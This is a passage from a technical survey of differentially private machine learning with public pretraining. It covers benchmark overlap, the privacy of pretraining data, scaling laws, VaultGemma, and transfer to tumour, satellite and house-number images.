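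"Zero-shot" also suggests that these models have had less exposure to the benchmark categories than they may have had. Pham and colleagues pretrained BASIC-L on a version of JFT with 5 billion images and 29,000 classes, and turned the class labels into captions. They explain that "zero-shot" only means that the model gets no labelled examples from the task itself. It may have seen the same categories in pretraining, for instance through a photograph with the file name "my_golden_retriever.jpg". CLIP's developers admit that they repeatedly checked its accuracy on full validation sets during development, so the benchmarks influenced the model indirectly.

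The CLIP results do allow a cleaner comparison on a single network. Its developers also trained a new final layer on its features, without privacy, for each dataset. The difference between that score and the zero-shot score is roughly how much private training of the final layer could hope to add:

| CLIP (ViT-L/14 version) | Zero-shot | Final layer trained, no privacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
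| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 87.5% | 9.6 |
| MNIST | 87.2% | 99.2% | 12.0 |
| Aircraft models | 36.1% | 69.4% | 33.3 |

With this network, a perfect private method could gain less than two points on CIFAR-10, and noise between runs can easily hide a difference that small. CIFAR-100 and the aircraft dataset aren't sensitive either, but they leave far more room to tell a good private method from a bad one. So the problem with CIFAR-10 is partly that it is easy. Harder web images would fix that, but they wouldn't show how the method performs on data unlike the web.

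### Arora and Ré's proposal to skip private training

Arora and Ré (2022) saw the strength of zero-shot models as an opportunity. In *Can Foundation Models Help Us Achieve Perfect Secrecy?*, they proposed sending a public model to each user's device to do private tasks there, prompted with a written instruction and at most a few of the user's own examples. They compared this with federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send back updates instead of raw data. The federated models did not use differential privacy, which would have lowered their accuracy.

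Arora and Ré found the public models competitive on six of seven benchmarks from the privacy literature. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, GPT-3 reached 80.4% accuracy and federated learning reached 69.5%, but GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the federated model had one million. The six also include CIFAR-10, where CLIP's smaller version reached 88.2%. That is higher than a federated model trained from scratch (86.9%) but lower than one that started from a pretrained network (98.5%).

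The failures fit the overlap argument better than the successes do. On a set of handwritten characters with 62 classes, CLIP got 22.3% and federated learning got 81.0%. On 20News, where the task is to identify the topic of a newsgroup post, plain GPT-3 got 31.3% and federated learning got 51.4%, although a much smaller model built to compare texts reached 63.4%. Arora and Ré also gave GPT-3 two easier versions with only four topics each. It did well when the topics were politics, cars, baseball and medicine, but accuracy fell by 55% when they were politics, the politics of guns, Middle East politics and religion.

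Most language models learn from web crawls that include Reddit, so Arora and Ré also checked whether the Reddit benchmark, a next-word prediction task, was contaminated. They tested Grover, a family of models pretrained only on news articles. Grover matched or slightly beat GPT models of similar size, so leaked Reddit posts don't explain the result.

Their ε = 0 is also a different guarantee from CLIP's. A zero-shot model depends on no private record, so its developer can publish it and everything it produces. Once a user puts private examples in a prompt, the answers depend on those examples, so the guarantee holds only if the data and the answers never leave the device.

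### Three baselines for a fair report

An accuracy figure for private fine-tuning means little without others to compare it with. Three baselines, ideally from the same network, separate the contributions of public data, private data and privacy:

- Zero-shot accuracy. Subtracting it from the private model's accuracy gives what the private examples added.
- Private training from scratch, at the same ε. Subtracting it gives what the public data added.
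- Non-private fine-tuning. Subtracting the private model's accuracy from it gives what privacy took away.

The ImageNet figures at ε = 8 give a rough illustration, though they come from different networks. The best private model reached 88.5%, against 39.4% for the best from-scratch result that Tramèr and colleagues cite, 85.7% for zero-shot and 89.9% for non-private fine-tuning. Public data added about 49 points, private data added about 3, and privacy lowered accuracy by 1.4. The private examples could add only about four points over zero-shot, so a paper that reported only the 1.4-point difference would give the false impression that private training had nearly matched ordinary training at learning ImageNet.

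Few papers report private training from scratch, non-private fine-tuning and a zero-shot score together. Li and colleagues report the first two for turning restaurant tables into text, but no zero-shot score. Berrada and colleagues give non-private scores for their medical images but, as Tramèr and colleagues complain, no results for private training from scratch, so the value of the pretraining is hard to judge.

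Networks without a text encoder, such as those De's team pretrained on ImageNet, can't classify from a written description. A developer can still get a score at ε = 0 when the private classes overlap with the pretraining classes, for example by counting any ImageNet dog breed as "dog". If no such mapping exists because the private classes are new, that suggests the benchmark tests something the network didn't learn in pretraining.

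### Transfermania and Privacyland

Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds, and we can't tell from current benchmarks which one we are in. In "Transfermania", public data are a good match for all the sensitive tasks people care about. A hospital could use a public model as it is, or fine-tune it lightly with privacy, and the accuracy problem would be largely solved. In "Privacyland", most sensitive tasks have little in common with public data, so web pretraining would often help little, and progress would depend on better private training and more sensitive data.

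CIFAR-10 scores would be high whether public pretraining helps on sensitive tasks or only on benchmarks that resemble the public data. To find out which is true, researchers have to test on data that resemble those in sensitive tasks. Tramèr and colleagues suggest datasets whose owners have released them for research, such as medical records, emails and film ratings, but deliberately don't recommend a particular benchmark. They also urge researchers to keep working on private training without public data in either case.

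The two worlds are better seen as ends of a scale, because one model can be near one end for some tasks and near the other for the rest. BASIC-L got 97.5% on CIFAR-10 but 40.3% on MNIST. Pham and colleagues attribute the MNIST score to how few handwritten digits the model's training data contained. BASIC-L also did little better than guessing on PCam, a set of lymph-node images that Tramèr and colleagues cite as a warning for medicine.

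A dataset can also be absent from the pretraining data and still resemble them in part. Arora and Ré had GPT-3 extract phone numbers and prices from human-trafficking advertisements that were not in its pretraining data. The writers of these advertisements disguise the numbers and prices to avoid the police. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 94.1% of phone numbers and 86.6% of prices right, compared with 61.4% and 58.6% for rules that analysts wrote. But Arora and Ré point out that phone numbers and prices are familiar ideas from the web, even if these spellings are not. Months before Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, they asked whether standard benchmarks represent sensitive tasks.

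### Replies to the argument

Researchers who use CIFAR-10 can reply that they were testing a general recipe and never cared about CIFAR-10 itself. Tramèr and colleagues accept that this was the aim, but object that the scores don't separate the quality of the recipe from the quality of the pretraining. Comparing private methods on the same pretrained network partly solves this problem, but the methods might rank differently on data unlike the pretraining data. In the analysis by Ke's team, good features favour training only the final layer, so benchmarks with excellent features may lead developers to choose a method that does badly when the features are poor.

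Another possible reply is that overlap is realistic. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* makes a similar point about contamination: so much is on the internet that a model may well be used on images it saw in pretraining. Many private datasets do look like public ones. A family's photographs resemble other families' photographs on the web, and Tramèr and colleagues themselves give the example of a company's private chat messages, which share their grammar and structure with public text. For data like these, the existing benchmarks may be a fair guide. Nobody has measured what share of sensitive tasks use such data, so the premise that many use data unlike public data remains unproven.

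The argument also doesn't show that private fine-tuning fails on unfamiliar data. Its evidence comes largely from zero-shot tests, which a model can fail even when its features are useful. CLIP's training data held almost no images like MNIST's, and its best zero-shot score on MNIST was 88%, below the 92.5% of a simple classifier on raw pixels. But a new final layer trained on the same CLIP features reached 99.2%, so the features did transfer. That layer was trained without privacy protection, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy would survive the noise that private training adds.

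Berrada and colleagues agreed with the criticism of earlier work, writing that it had shown private fine-tuning to be effective only on data very similar to the pretraining data. In the 2024 version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues count the Berrada team's chest X-ray results as evidence for Transfermania, though from only a few pairs of datasets. They also say the research they criticise took an important step for the field by showing that privacy need not ruin accuracy on some complex tasks. Their paper won a best paper award at ICML, and in a later interview with AIhub, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024), Kamath said it was still unclear whether such models would be useful in real sensitive applications.

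## The argument that the pretraining data need protection too

Tramèr and colleagues object to public pretraining mainly because the pretraining data describe real people too, and private fine-tuning gives those people no protection. The weakness of the benchmarks is a secondary complaint, so they would still object if public pretraining worked as well on hospital scans as it does on CIFAR-10.

### The man whose phone number GPT-2 knew

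Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² and advertises the resulting model as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model outputs his real number, followed by his fax number, postal address and email address.

When Peter W. complains, the company correctly answers that its guarantee holds and strongly protects every chat message. But the phone number came from a report he had sent to the government years earlier with some technical documents, and that report ended up in GPT-2's pretraining data. The company is invented, but Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 has memorized his number. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT had also memorized many people's phone numbers from its pretraining data.

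Anyone could have read that report on the web, so in one sense the number was public. The argument depends on the difference between data that are publicly accessible and data that are not sensitive. People usually publish facts about themselves for some purpose, as when a scientist puts an email address on a paper so that readers can ask about it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based a theory of privacy on this idea. In her theory, using information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where someone first shared it.

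Other people's data is online even though they never chose to publish it. GPT-2's training data included a log of several thousand chat-room messages in which a few people argued about politics, probably without knowing that anyone was recording them. Many security cameras stream to the open internet because their owners never secured them. According to one news report, a programmer uploaded the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet to GitHub by mistake, the coding assistant Copilot memorised it, and another user emptied the wallet.

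An obvious objection is that the harm happened when the information went online, before anyone trained a model on it. Tramèr and colleagues reply with a comparison to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one convenient place. Most people think doxing is wrong even if every detail was already online. Tramèr and colleagues present this as a moral judgement and do not address the law.

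How much a model adds to the harm depends on how easily people could already find the data. A search engine would probably have found Peter W.'s number just as fast. The chat-room log is a worse case, because few people would ever have come across it. It also matters whether the pretrained model was already available. Anyone can download GPT-2, so a privately fine-tuned copy reveals little that the original doesn't. But if a company pretrains a network on its internal collection, releasing the fine-tuned version may give outsiders their first chance to probe it for those data.

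All of this applies to ordinary chatbots too, but Tramèr and colleagues think it matters more for private learning because the models are labelled "private". Someone whose details leak from such a model may stop trusting differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in the US census. *VaultGemma*, a paper by Google researchers, also says the label can create a false sense of security. It adds that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised, and that attackers can search for this most easily when they have the model's weights.

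### Better labels, cleaner data and consent

The simplest remedy is to say exactly what the guarantee covers. The imaginary company could have written that its model satisfies ε = 0.1 for each chat message, and that the web text behind GPT-2 has no guarantee. That would address the complaint about misleading labels, but it wouldn't keep Peter W.'s number out of the model, and it would be hard for readers to understand. People struggle to understand differential privacy even when there is only one dataset, according to user research. With two, they also need to know which one contains their data, and often they can't find out.

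Developers could instead pretrain only on data that carry little risk. Tramèr and colleagues suggest heavily edited sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have agreed to this use. Openly licensed text is a related idea, but a licence shows only that the author allows copying, not that the people described in the text would agree. Whoever posted the chat-room log, for example, could have attached an open licence to it without asking the other people in it.

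The other difficulty is that much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from huge collections that nobody has checked closely. In 2024 it was an open question whether carefully chosen data could do as well. Even much-studied datasets have turned out to contain things they shouldn't. ImageNet includes nudity and pictures of children. The makers of TinyImages, the source of CIFAR-10, withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images. Two of the largest open collections were also taken down, LAION-5B because it linked to images of child sexual abuse, and the Pile, a text collection, after a copyright complaint.

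Software can do some of the checking. OpenAI's small model Privacy Filter marks names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and similar items in text. Its developers took a pretrained language model, replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that labels each word or word piece, and trained it on public and artificial examples. A filter like this would probably catch Peter W.'s phone number. It would have much more trouble with the political argument, which contains no telltale string of digits and is sensitive because the participants thought they were talking privately.

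Asking for consent has problems of its own. Users who agree to share their data with an app "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see the data, but not that other users could later get parts of it back out of a model. Their consent means little unless the request explains that risk. A person who agrees to share a conversation or a group photograph also can't consent for the others in it. For most web pages, a developer has no practical way to find the right person to ask.

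### Sending private data to a provider

Tramèr and colleagues raise a related worry about the privacy of people who use the finished model. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about the training records from the model, but not what the company running the model can read in users' prompts. Running the model on the user's own phone avoids this problem, but the best private results came from models far too large for that. MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, has about 25 million weights. The language models in the research on private fine-tuning were between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

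A developer who needs a certain accuracy may then have to choose between protecting the training records and protecting users' data. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model with a strong guarantee protects the training records, but users have to upload their data to a server. A small model fine-tuned with a weak guarantee or none lets users keep their data on their devices, but it may leak its training records. A model too large to run on the devices of the training data's owners is also too large to train there, so the owners have to hand over their records or do without the strong guarantee.

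Small models have improved much since then. Gemma 3 1B, Google's one-billion-weight model from 2025, correctly answers 39.8% of the questions on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 2019. A billion weights take up 4 GB at ordinary precision and less when compressed, so a model of this size fits on a recent phone. Researchers have also fine-tuned models of this size with differential privacy, as in the Llama 3.2 experiments on long documents. But the most capable models still run only in data centres.

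For those, companies have turned to sealed hardware, an approach called confidential computing. The chip runs the model in an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator can't read, and it issues a signed statement of what software is running there, which a customer can check before sending anything. In 2024, Tramèr and colleagues thought such hardware unlikely to cope with models of a billion weights. That judgement is now out of date. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running such systems.

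OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company had begun testing its own version, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside the isolated hardware, so in theory OpenAI's own engineers can't read them (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). The service is for businesses. OpenAI's product page listed it as an alpha release with no price yet (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026).

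Sealed hardware is meant to go further than a promise to delete data, by making the data technically impossible to read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) commits the company not to keep eligible customers' prompts and answers once it has processed a request, but customers have to trust OpenAI to follow that policy. The LessWrong essay illustrates why this difference matters with OpenAI's copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, in which the company had to hand over 20 million user chats. OpenAI couldn't have handed over chats that it had never kept and couldn't read.

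Sealed hardware still requires some trust in the chip's manufacturer, the network operators and the systems that watch for abuse, as the essay also points out. It must also protect the data at every step. Anthropic says its systems must handle a prompt in readable form on both the server that receives the request and the one that runs the model. Not every AI chip fully supports confidential computing, so Anthropic has explored placing a small, secure program in front of the chips to load and run the model.

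None of this helps Peter W. Sealed hardware hides what users type, and a model running inside it can still recite his phone number.

### Scaling laws for private pretraining

Protecting a person whose data is in the pretraining set requires a guarantee that covers that data, so developers must run DP-SGD from the first step. Until 2025, the largest models trained this way had hundreds of millions of weights. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how developers should allocate a given amount of computing to train larger ones.

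A scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from what goes into training it. Ordinary scaling laws need only the size of the model and the amount of training text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. Under differential privacy the noise matters too. McKenna's team measured it with the noise-batch ratio,

σ̄ = σ / B

which is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight's average gradient when the clipping threshold is 1. They then estimated the loss as a function L(M, T, σ̄) of the number of weights M, the number of steps T and this ratio.

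To find the function, they trained BERT-type models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They used 18 noise levels, each half the one before, plus a run without noise, and trained for up to 128,000 steps. They smoothed the results and interpolated between them. For longer runs, they extended each curve with the formula L = E + A/T^α, where E is the loss that training would approach if it never stopped.

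A developer can use the result like this:

1. Fix the amount of computing, the privacy budget ε, and the number of people N, each of whom contributes one sequence of S tokens.
2. List the combinations of M, B and T that use up the computing, which is about 6·M·B·S·T arithmetic operations.
3. For each combination, have a privacy accountant calculate the smallest σ̄ that satisfies ε.
4. Look up L(M, T, σ̄) and choose the combination with the lowest loss.

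In the third step, the team assumed that a much larger batch with the same σ̄ would give the same loss as the batches of 1,024 sequences used in all its own runs. That is reasonable as long as the privacy noise outweighs the randomness from drawing different examples, but it may understate the benefit of large batches.

The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, and the best ordinary model has about 10 billion. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight. The team also compared three ways of using 10¹⁹ operations to train on data from 10 million people. The one closest to ordinary practice, a 335-million-weight model trained for 7,500 steps with batches of 1,295, did very badly at most privacy budgets. Well-chosen settings used a fifth of the computing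 to reach about the same loss as the best of the three.

More computing also stops helping at some point, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations. The approximation for ε given earlier shows why. It depends on r = q√T / (√2·σ), where q = B/N. Putting σ = σ̄·B into it gives

r = √T / (√2 · N · σ̄)

and the batch size has cancelled out. At first, larger batches do reduce the noise, because σ is small and ε is very sensitive to it. Once σ is above about 2, the approximation holds and a still larger batch leaves σ̄ where it was. From then on, a developer can reduce the noise only by finding more people, accepting a larger ε or taking fewer steps.

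McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could require data from a billion people, a privacy budget of ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations. Ordinary scaling laws would suggest a model about 20 times larger for twice as many examples. Very few organisations have data on that scale, so a handful of companies would do the private pretraining and others would fine-tune their models.

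### VaultGemma

Google did roughly this in 2025. Its researchers refined the scaling laws, used them to plan VaultGemma, and released the model's weights in September. The model's loss was within 1% of their prediction. *VaultGemma* describes it as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start.

They used the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and σ ≈ 0.61. That makes about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data and 53,000 tokens per weight, well inside the range McKenna's team had recommended. Because the batches were so large, the noise vector was only about 0.04 times as long as the clipping threshold, although it had a billion entries. In the earlier example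 of fine-tuning 9 million weights with batches of 4,096, it was 2.2 times as long as the threshold.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. The team drew batches by a close approximation to independent random sampling and used a privacy accountant designed for that method, so the stated ε avoids the mismatch between sampling and accounting that affects training on shuffled data.

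The scores are much lower than those of a recent ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2% | – | 49.3% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |

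Google's researchers say VaultGemma performs like ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is fair on average, though it is nine points behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, and 13 points behind on its worst test. The table also can't isolate the effect of privacy on accuracy, because Gemma 3 is a newer model with a newer training recipe, and GPT-2 has 50% more weights and much older data. Measuring that effect would require training the same network on the same data without noise.

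The memorisation result was much better. The team took about a million samples from the training data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each sample, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, with up to 10% of the text changed. Every ordinary Gemma model produced some matches, even though Google had filtered certain personal information out of the training data. They detected none from VaultGemma. A test on a million samples can't rule out a rare leak elsewhere in billions of sequences, but VaultGemma's formal guarantee supports the result.

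That guarantee weakens when text appears more than once. Google's researchers sampled documents from high-quality sources more often, so some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, although the figure is below three for most sources. They count each copy as a separate record. Ignoring δ, a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for one sequence becomes ε ≤ 14 for seven identical ones, which raises the limit on how much the probability of an outcome can change from a factor of 7.4 to about 1.2 million. These are worst-case limits, and the true leakage may be far smaller. Long documents raise a similar problem even without copies, because a document that fills ten sequences counts as ten records.

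Web text also repeats information. VaultGemma's guarantee covers Peter W.'s number if it was in a single sequence. But if fifty websites copied the government report, the number is in at least fifty sequences, and learning it is hardly different from learning the capital of France. Tramèr and colleagues had already warned that protecting individual sentences isn't enough unless the developer first finds and removes every repeated mention of a sensitive fact. The natural remedy is to protect everything about one person as a single record, but web text rarely shows which pages concern the same person.

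### Starting with a little public data

In *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise. They first pretrain a model without differential privacy on a small amount of public data, then continue with differential privacy on a much larger amount. The privacy guarantee covers everyone whose data is in the larger set.

Their case for it rests on an estimate of how much one training step can reduce the loss. With the best possible step size, the improvement per example is about

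½ · ‖G‖⁴ / [ B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²·tr(H) / (B·c²) ]

Here G is the true gradient, H describes how the error surface curves, and tr(H) is the total curvature over all directions. Σ measures how much the examples' gradients differ, and c is the average factor by which clipping shrinks them. The last term in the denominator, which Bu's team call the decelerator, exists only because of the privacy noise. A larger batch shrinks this term but increases the first, so an intermediate batch size is best. At that size, private training makes as much progress per example as ordinary training with batches twice as large.

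The decelerator is proportional to the total curvature, so the team measured how curvature changed while they trained an image network on CIFAR-100. When they started from random weights, curvature rose sharply within five passes over the data and stayed high until about the fortieth. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network, it dropped quickly. Most of the harm from noise therefore comes early in pretraining, and a little public data can get the model through some of that period without noise. This fits Ganesh and colleagues' account, in which a model first has to find a good valley of the loss, and adds a measurable quantity to it.

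In the same analysis, clipping did less harm than noise during pretraining, and runs with clipping but no noise learned almost as fast as ordinary ones. Bu's team think clipping does more harm than noise in fine-tuning. The RoBERTa experiments of Dadsetan and Rudzicz also suggest this.

With 10% public data and ε = 8, their model reached 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a hard test with many thousands of categories. To check how useful its features were, they then fine-tuned it without privacy on other datasets. It reached 60.0% on iNaturalist-2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 55.7% on Places-365. De's team had reached 57.0% on Places-365, also without privacy, with a different network pretrained on 300 million unprotected images. This rough comparison suggests that protecting most of the pretraining data had little effect on the quality of the features.

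The images in the public part still have no privacy guarantee, and ε = 8 is a weak guarantee for the rest. But the method makes the other remedies more practical, because a developer who can't check a whole web-sized collection, or get consent for it, may be able to do so for a tenth of it.

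## Evidence from private images unlike the public ones

Four teams have tested private fine-tuning on tumour tissue, satellite photographs, chest X-rays, retinas and house numbers. Public pretraining helped in nearly all of these experiments, by anything from a fraction of a point to 67 points. How different the private images looked from the public ones was a poor predictor of the size of the gain. Tramèr and colleagues had doubted that pretraining would teach a network anything useful for private images that look nothing like web photographs, and without that benefit it would not be worth its risks.

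### Tumour tissue and satellite photographs

Thaker, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, ran the most direct test. They took a version of CLIP that had learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, and used its vision network, ViT-B/32. Zero-shot, this model gets 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and 66.6% on ImageNet. They then picked three datasets on which it does badly:

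- **PCam** asks whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour.
- **fMoW** (Functional Map of the World) asks which of 62 classes a satellite image belongs to.
- **RESISC45** is another satellite task, with 45 classes.

They cite an analysis that found satellite and aerial pictures make up only 0.03% of LAION-2B, which is still about 600,000 of its two billion images.

Before adding privacy, they measured what the model could do on each task without it:

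| No privacy | PCam | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.2% | 1.64% | 56.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Pretrained, final layer only | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |

Random guessing would get 50% on tumours, 1.6% on fMoW and 2.2% on RESISC45. The zero-shot model therefore performed at about chance on the first two, but on RESISC45 it beat a network that had trained on the satellite images. Thaker's team call the zero-shot results unusable on all three tasks. That's fair for deployment, but CLIP had clearly learned a good deal about RESISC45 already.

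They then trained privately, with one image as the privacy unit, at ε = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The version that Thaker and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 plots the results:

- On PCam, every private model scored between 70% and 82.5%. Training the final layer on CLIP's features beat private training from scratch by at most about 4 points.
- On fMoW, private training from scratch got about 10% at small ε. The final layer did much better, but even the best private model stayed below 40%.
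- On RESISC45, private training from scratch also got about 10% at small ε. Training the final layer beat private fine-tuning of the whole network by more than 50 points at every ε.

The largest gain over private training from scratch was 67 points. It must have been on RESISC45, because the ranges for the other two tasks rule out a gain that large.

PCam is the only medical dataset of the three, and it shows the smallest gain from public pretraining. Pretraining added 4 to 5 points there without privacy and about as much with it, whereas public data usually help private models far more than non-private ones. Privacy lowered the accuracy of models trained from scratch on PCam by at most about 8 points, so there was little lost accuracy for public data to recover.

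On fMoW, Thaker's team describe a privately trained final layer as close to non-private accuracy. Its accuracy is close to the 42.1% that the same layer reaches when trained without privacy. Fine-tuning every layer without privacy reaches 58.2%, at least 18 points more than any of the private models.

The quality of the pretraining mattered here too. Replacing CLIP's features with ones learned from a collection of 14 million images lowered accuracy on all three tasks, but accuracy was still higher than with private training from scratch.

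### Why training only the final layer won

Under privacy, training only the final layer gave higher accuracy than full fine-tuning on all three datasets, although full fine-tuning was 16 points better on fMoW without privacy. The obvious reason is that training more weights adds more noise. The final layer for RESISC45 has about 23,000 weights and the whole network about 86 million, so with the same settings the noise vector is about 60 times as long when every layer is trained. The result agrees with the analysis by Ke's team, in which good features and heavy noise favour training only the final layer.

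The training settings probably exaggerated the lead of final-layer training. Thaker's team always used batches of 32 images, which is far too small for DP-SGD to work well. They also trained the final layer for 1,000 to 2,500 passes over the data, but the whole network for only 1 to 10. Teams that used much larger batches found that training the whole network was more accurate on most tasks. Berrada and colleagues got their best accuracy by training every layer on all their datasets except ImageNet. On retinal scans, described below, it beat training only the final layer by more than 11 points at ε = 8.

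Thaker's team note that training only the final layer takes far less memory and computing than training a whole network, which reduces the need to send private data to a cloud service. That advantage holds even where full fine-tuning would be somewhat more accurate.

### The shared-subspace theorem

CLIP couldn't recognise a tumour, yet its features helped a private model to do so. To explain how that is possible, Thaker's team analysed a simple model in which each example is a list x of d random numbers and the task is to predict

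y = xᵀBα + η

Here B is a d × k matrix, with k much smaller than d, and each column is a direction in the input space. The vector α holds one weight per direction, and η is random noise. All tasks, public and private, share the same B, but each has its own α.

The k directions might measure things like texture, colour and roundness. Public tasks could use them to tell cats from dogs, while the private task uses them to tell tumours from healthy tissue. No amount of public data can reveal which combination marks a tumour, because the private α may be entirely different from the public ones. Public data can reveal which k measurements are worth taking. The algorithm uses them for that and nothing else:

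1. Estimate the k directions from n₁ public examples, which have to come from varied enough tasks.
2. Reduce each private example from d numbers to k, its coordinates along those directions.
3. Fit the k weights to n₂ private examples with a version of DP-SGD.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the size of α, the extra error of the result is at most

k/n₂ + k²/(n₂²ε²) + γ²

The first term is the ordinary error from learning k weights from n₂ examples, and the second is the error added by privacy. In the third, γ is an upper bound on the sine of the largest angle between the estimated directions and the true ones, so it measures the error in step 1. Private regression on all d numbers, with no public data, has an error of about d/n₂ + d²/(n₂²ε²).

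For example, with d = 1,000, k = 10, 2,000 private examples and ε = 0.5, private regression on all 1,000 numbers has an error of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This is worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of about 1 if α has length 1. Private regression on the right 10 directions has an error of about 0.005. The privacy term shrinks most, by a factor of (d/k)² = 10,000.

If the private task doesn't lie in the shared subspace, the γ² term dominates the error. It depends on neither n₂ nor ε, so collecting more private data or accepting weaker privacy won't reduce it. In the worst case, the private task depends only on directions outside the subspace estimated from the public data, and the method learns nothing. Thaker's team also proved a matching lower bound: any private method that searches only within the estimated subspace has an error of at least about γ² on some task.

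A method that can leave the subspace doesn't have that floor. If γ² is 0.1 in the example above, private regression on all 1,000 numbers overtakes the subspace method at about 13,000 private examples. With fewer examples, the imperfect public features are still the better choice. A mismatch between public and private data therefore does more harm to an organisation with plenty of private data, which could have learned better features for itself.

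How realistic the theorem's assumption is depends on the dataset. Thaker et al. found that CLIP's features for PCam images vary mostly along a few directions, and that a final layer trained on the features gets 83.5% accuracy. They report similar patterns for the satellite datasets. This is only weak support, because those few directions may not include the ones the labels depend on. A better test is to compare training only the final layer with training the whole model, both without privacy. The two are equally accurate on PCam, as the theorem assumes. On fMoW, training the whole model is 16 points more accurate, so part of what the task needs lies outside CLIP's features.

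The model is also linear, with Gaussian inputs, and Thaker's team acknowledges that real networks are more complicated. In a simulation that matched the model, with d = 25, k = 5 and 100 public tasks, increasing the number of public examples from 500 to 2,000 brought the private error close to the error with the true subspace. Beyond 2,000 examples, privacy noise mattered more than the quality of the subspace estimate.

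### House numbers were harder than tumours

Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, turned that gap into a measure, which they call transfer difficulty:

TD = 100 × (accuracy with all layers trained − accuracy with only the final layer trained) / accuracy with all layers trained

Both accuracies are measured without privacy. A value near zero means that the pretrained features already suit the task. The measure also depends on the number of classes and the size of the dataset, so it doesn't measure distribution shift alone.

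The formula gives about −1 for PCam, 2 for RESISC45 and 28 for fMoW, using the accuracies that Thaker's team report. Only fMoW is hard by this standard, and it's the one dataset where private accuracy stayed far below the best non-private result. The 67-point gain came from a task that the public features suited almost perfectly.

Tobaben's team studied the effect of scarce private data by fine-tuning two networks, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on small samples of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. SVHN consists of digits cut from photographs of house numbers. Although these are ordinary images, the dataset's transfer difficulty is high, presumably because a network can learn to recognise thousands of everyday objects without learning to tell a 3 from an 8.

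With 100 images per class, or 2% of the full training set, the private model passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. On SVHN, 100 images per class gave just over 20%, even with the weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 2, and with 500 per class the private model was still well short of the non-private one. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans would want to know which dataset its task more closely resembles.

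To match the accuracy of non-private training on 5 or 10 images per class, private training needed on average 4 to 8 times as many images at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the factor was 20 for training only the final layer and 35 for training the whole network.

In between those two options they tried FiLM, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed but rescales and shifts the outputs of chosen layers:

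new output = γ · (old output) + β

This γ is an adjustable number, unrelated to the angle in the theorem. In a ResNet-50, FiLM trains only 11,648 weights besides the final layer, fewer than 0.05% of the network. Tobaben's team tested it on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 varied datasets with 1,000 training images each, which includes specialised images and tasks about the structure of a scene. FiLM did about as well as the better of the two other options, or beat both. It lets the features adapt a little without exposing millions of weights to noise, so it suits a developer who can't tell in advance how well the public features fit.

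Their stated budgets are somewhat optimistic because ε doesn't account for the 20 combinations of settings they tried on the private data before each final run. They also set δ to 1/N, which is loose.

### Chest X-rays and retinal scans

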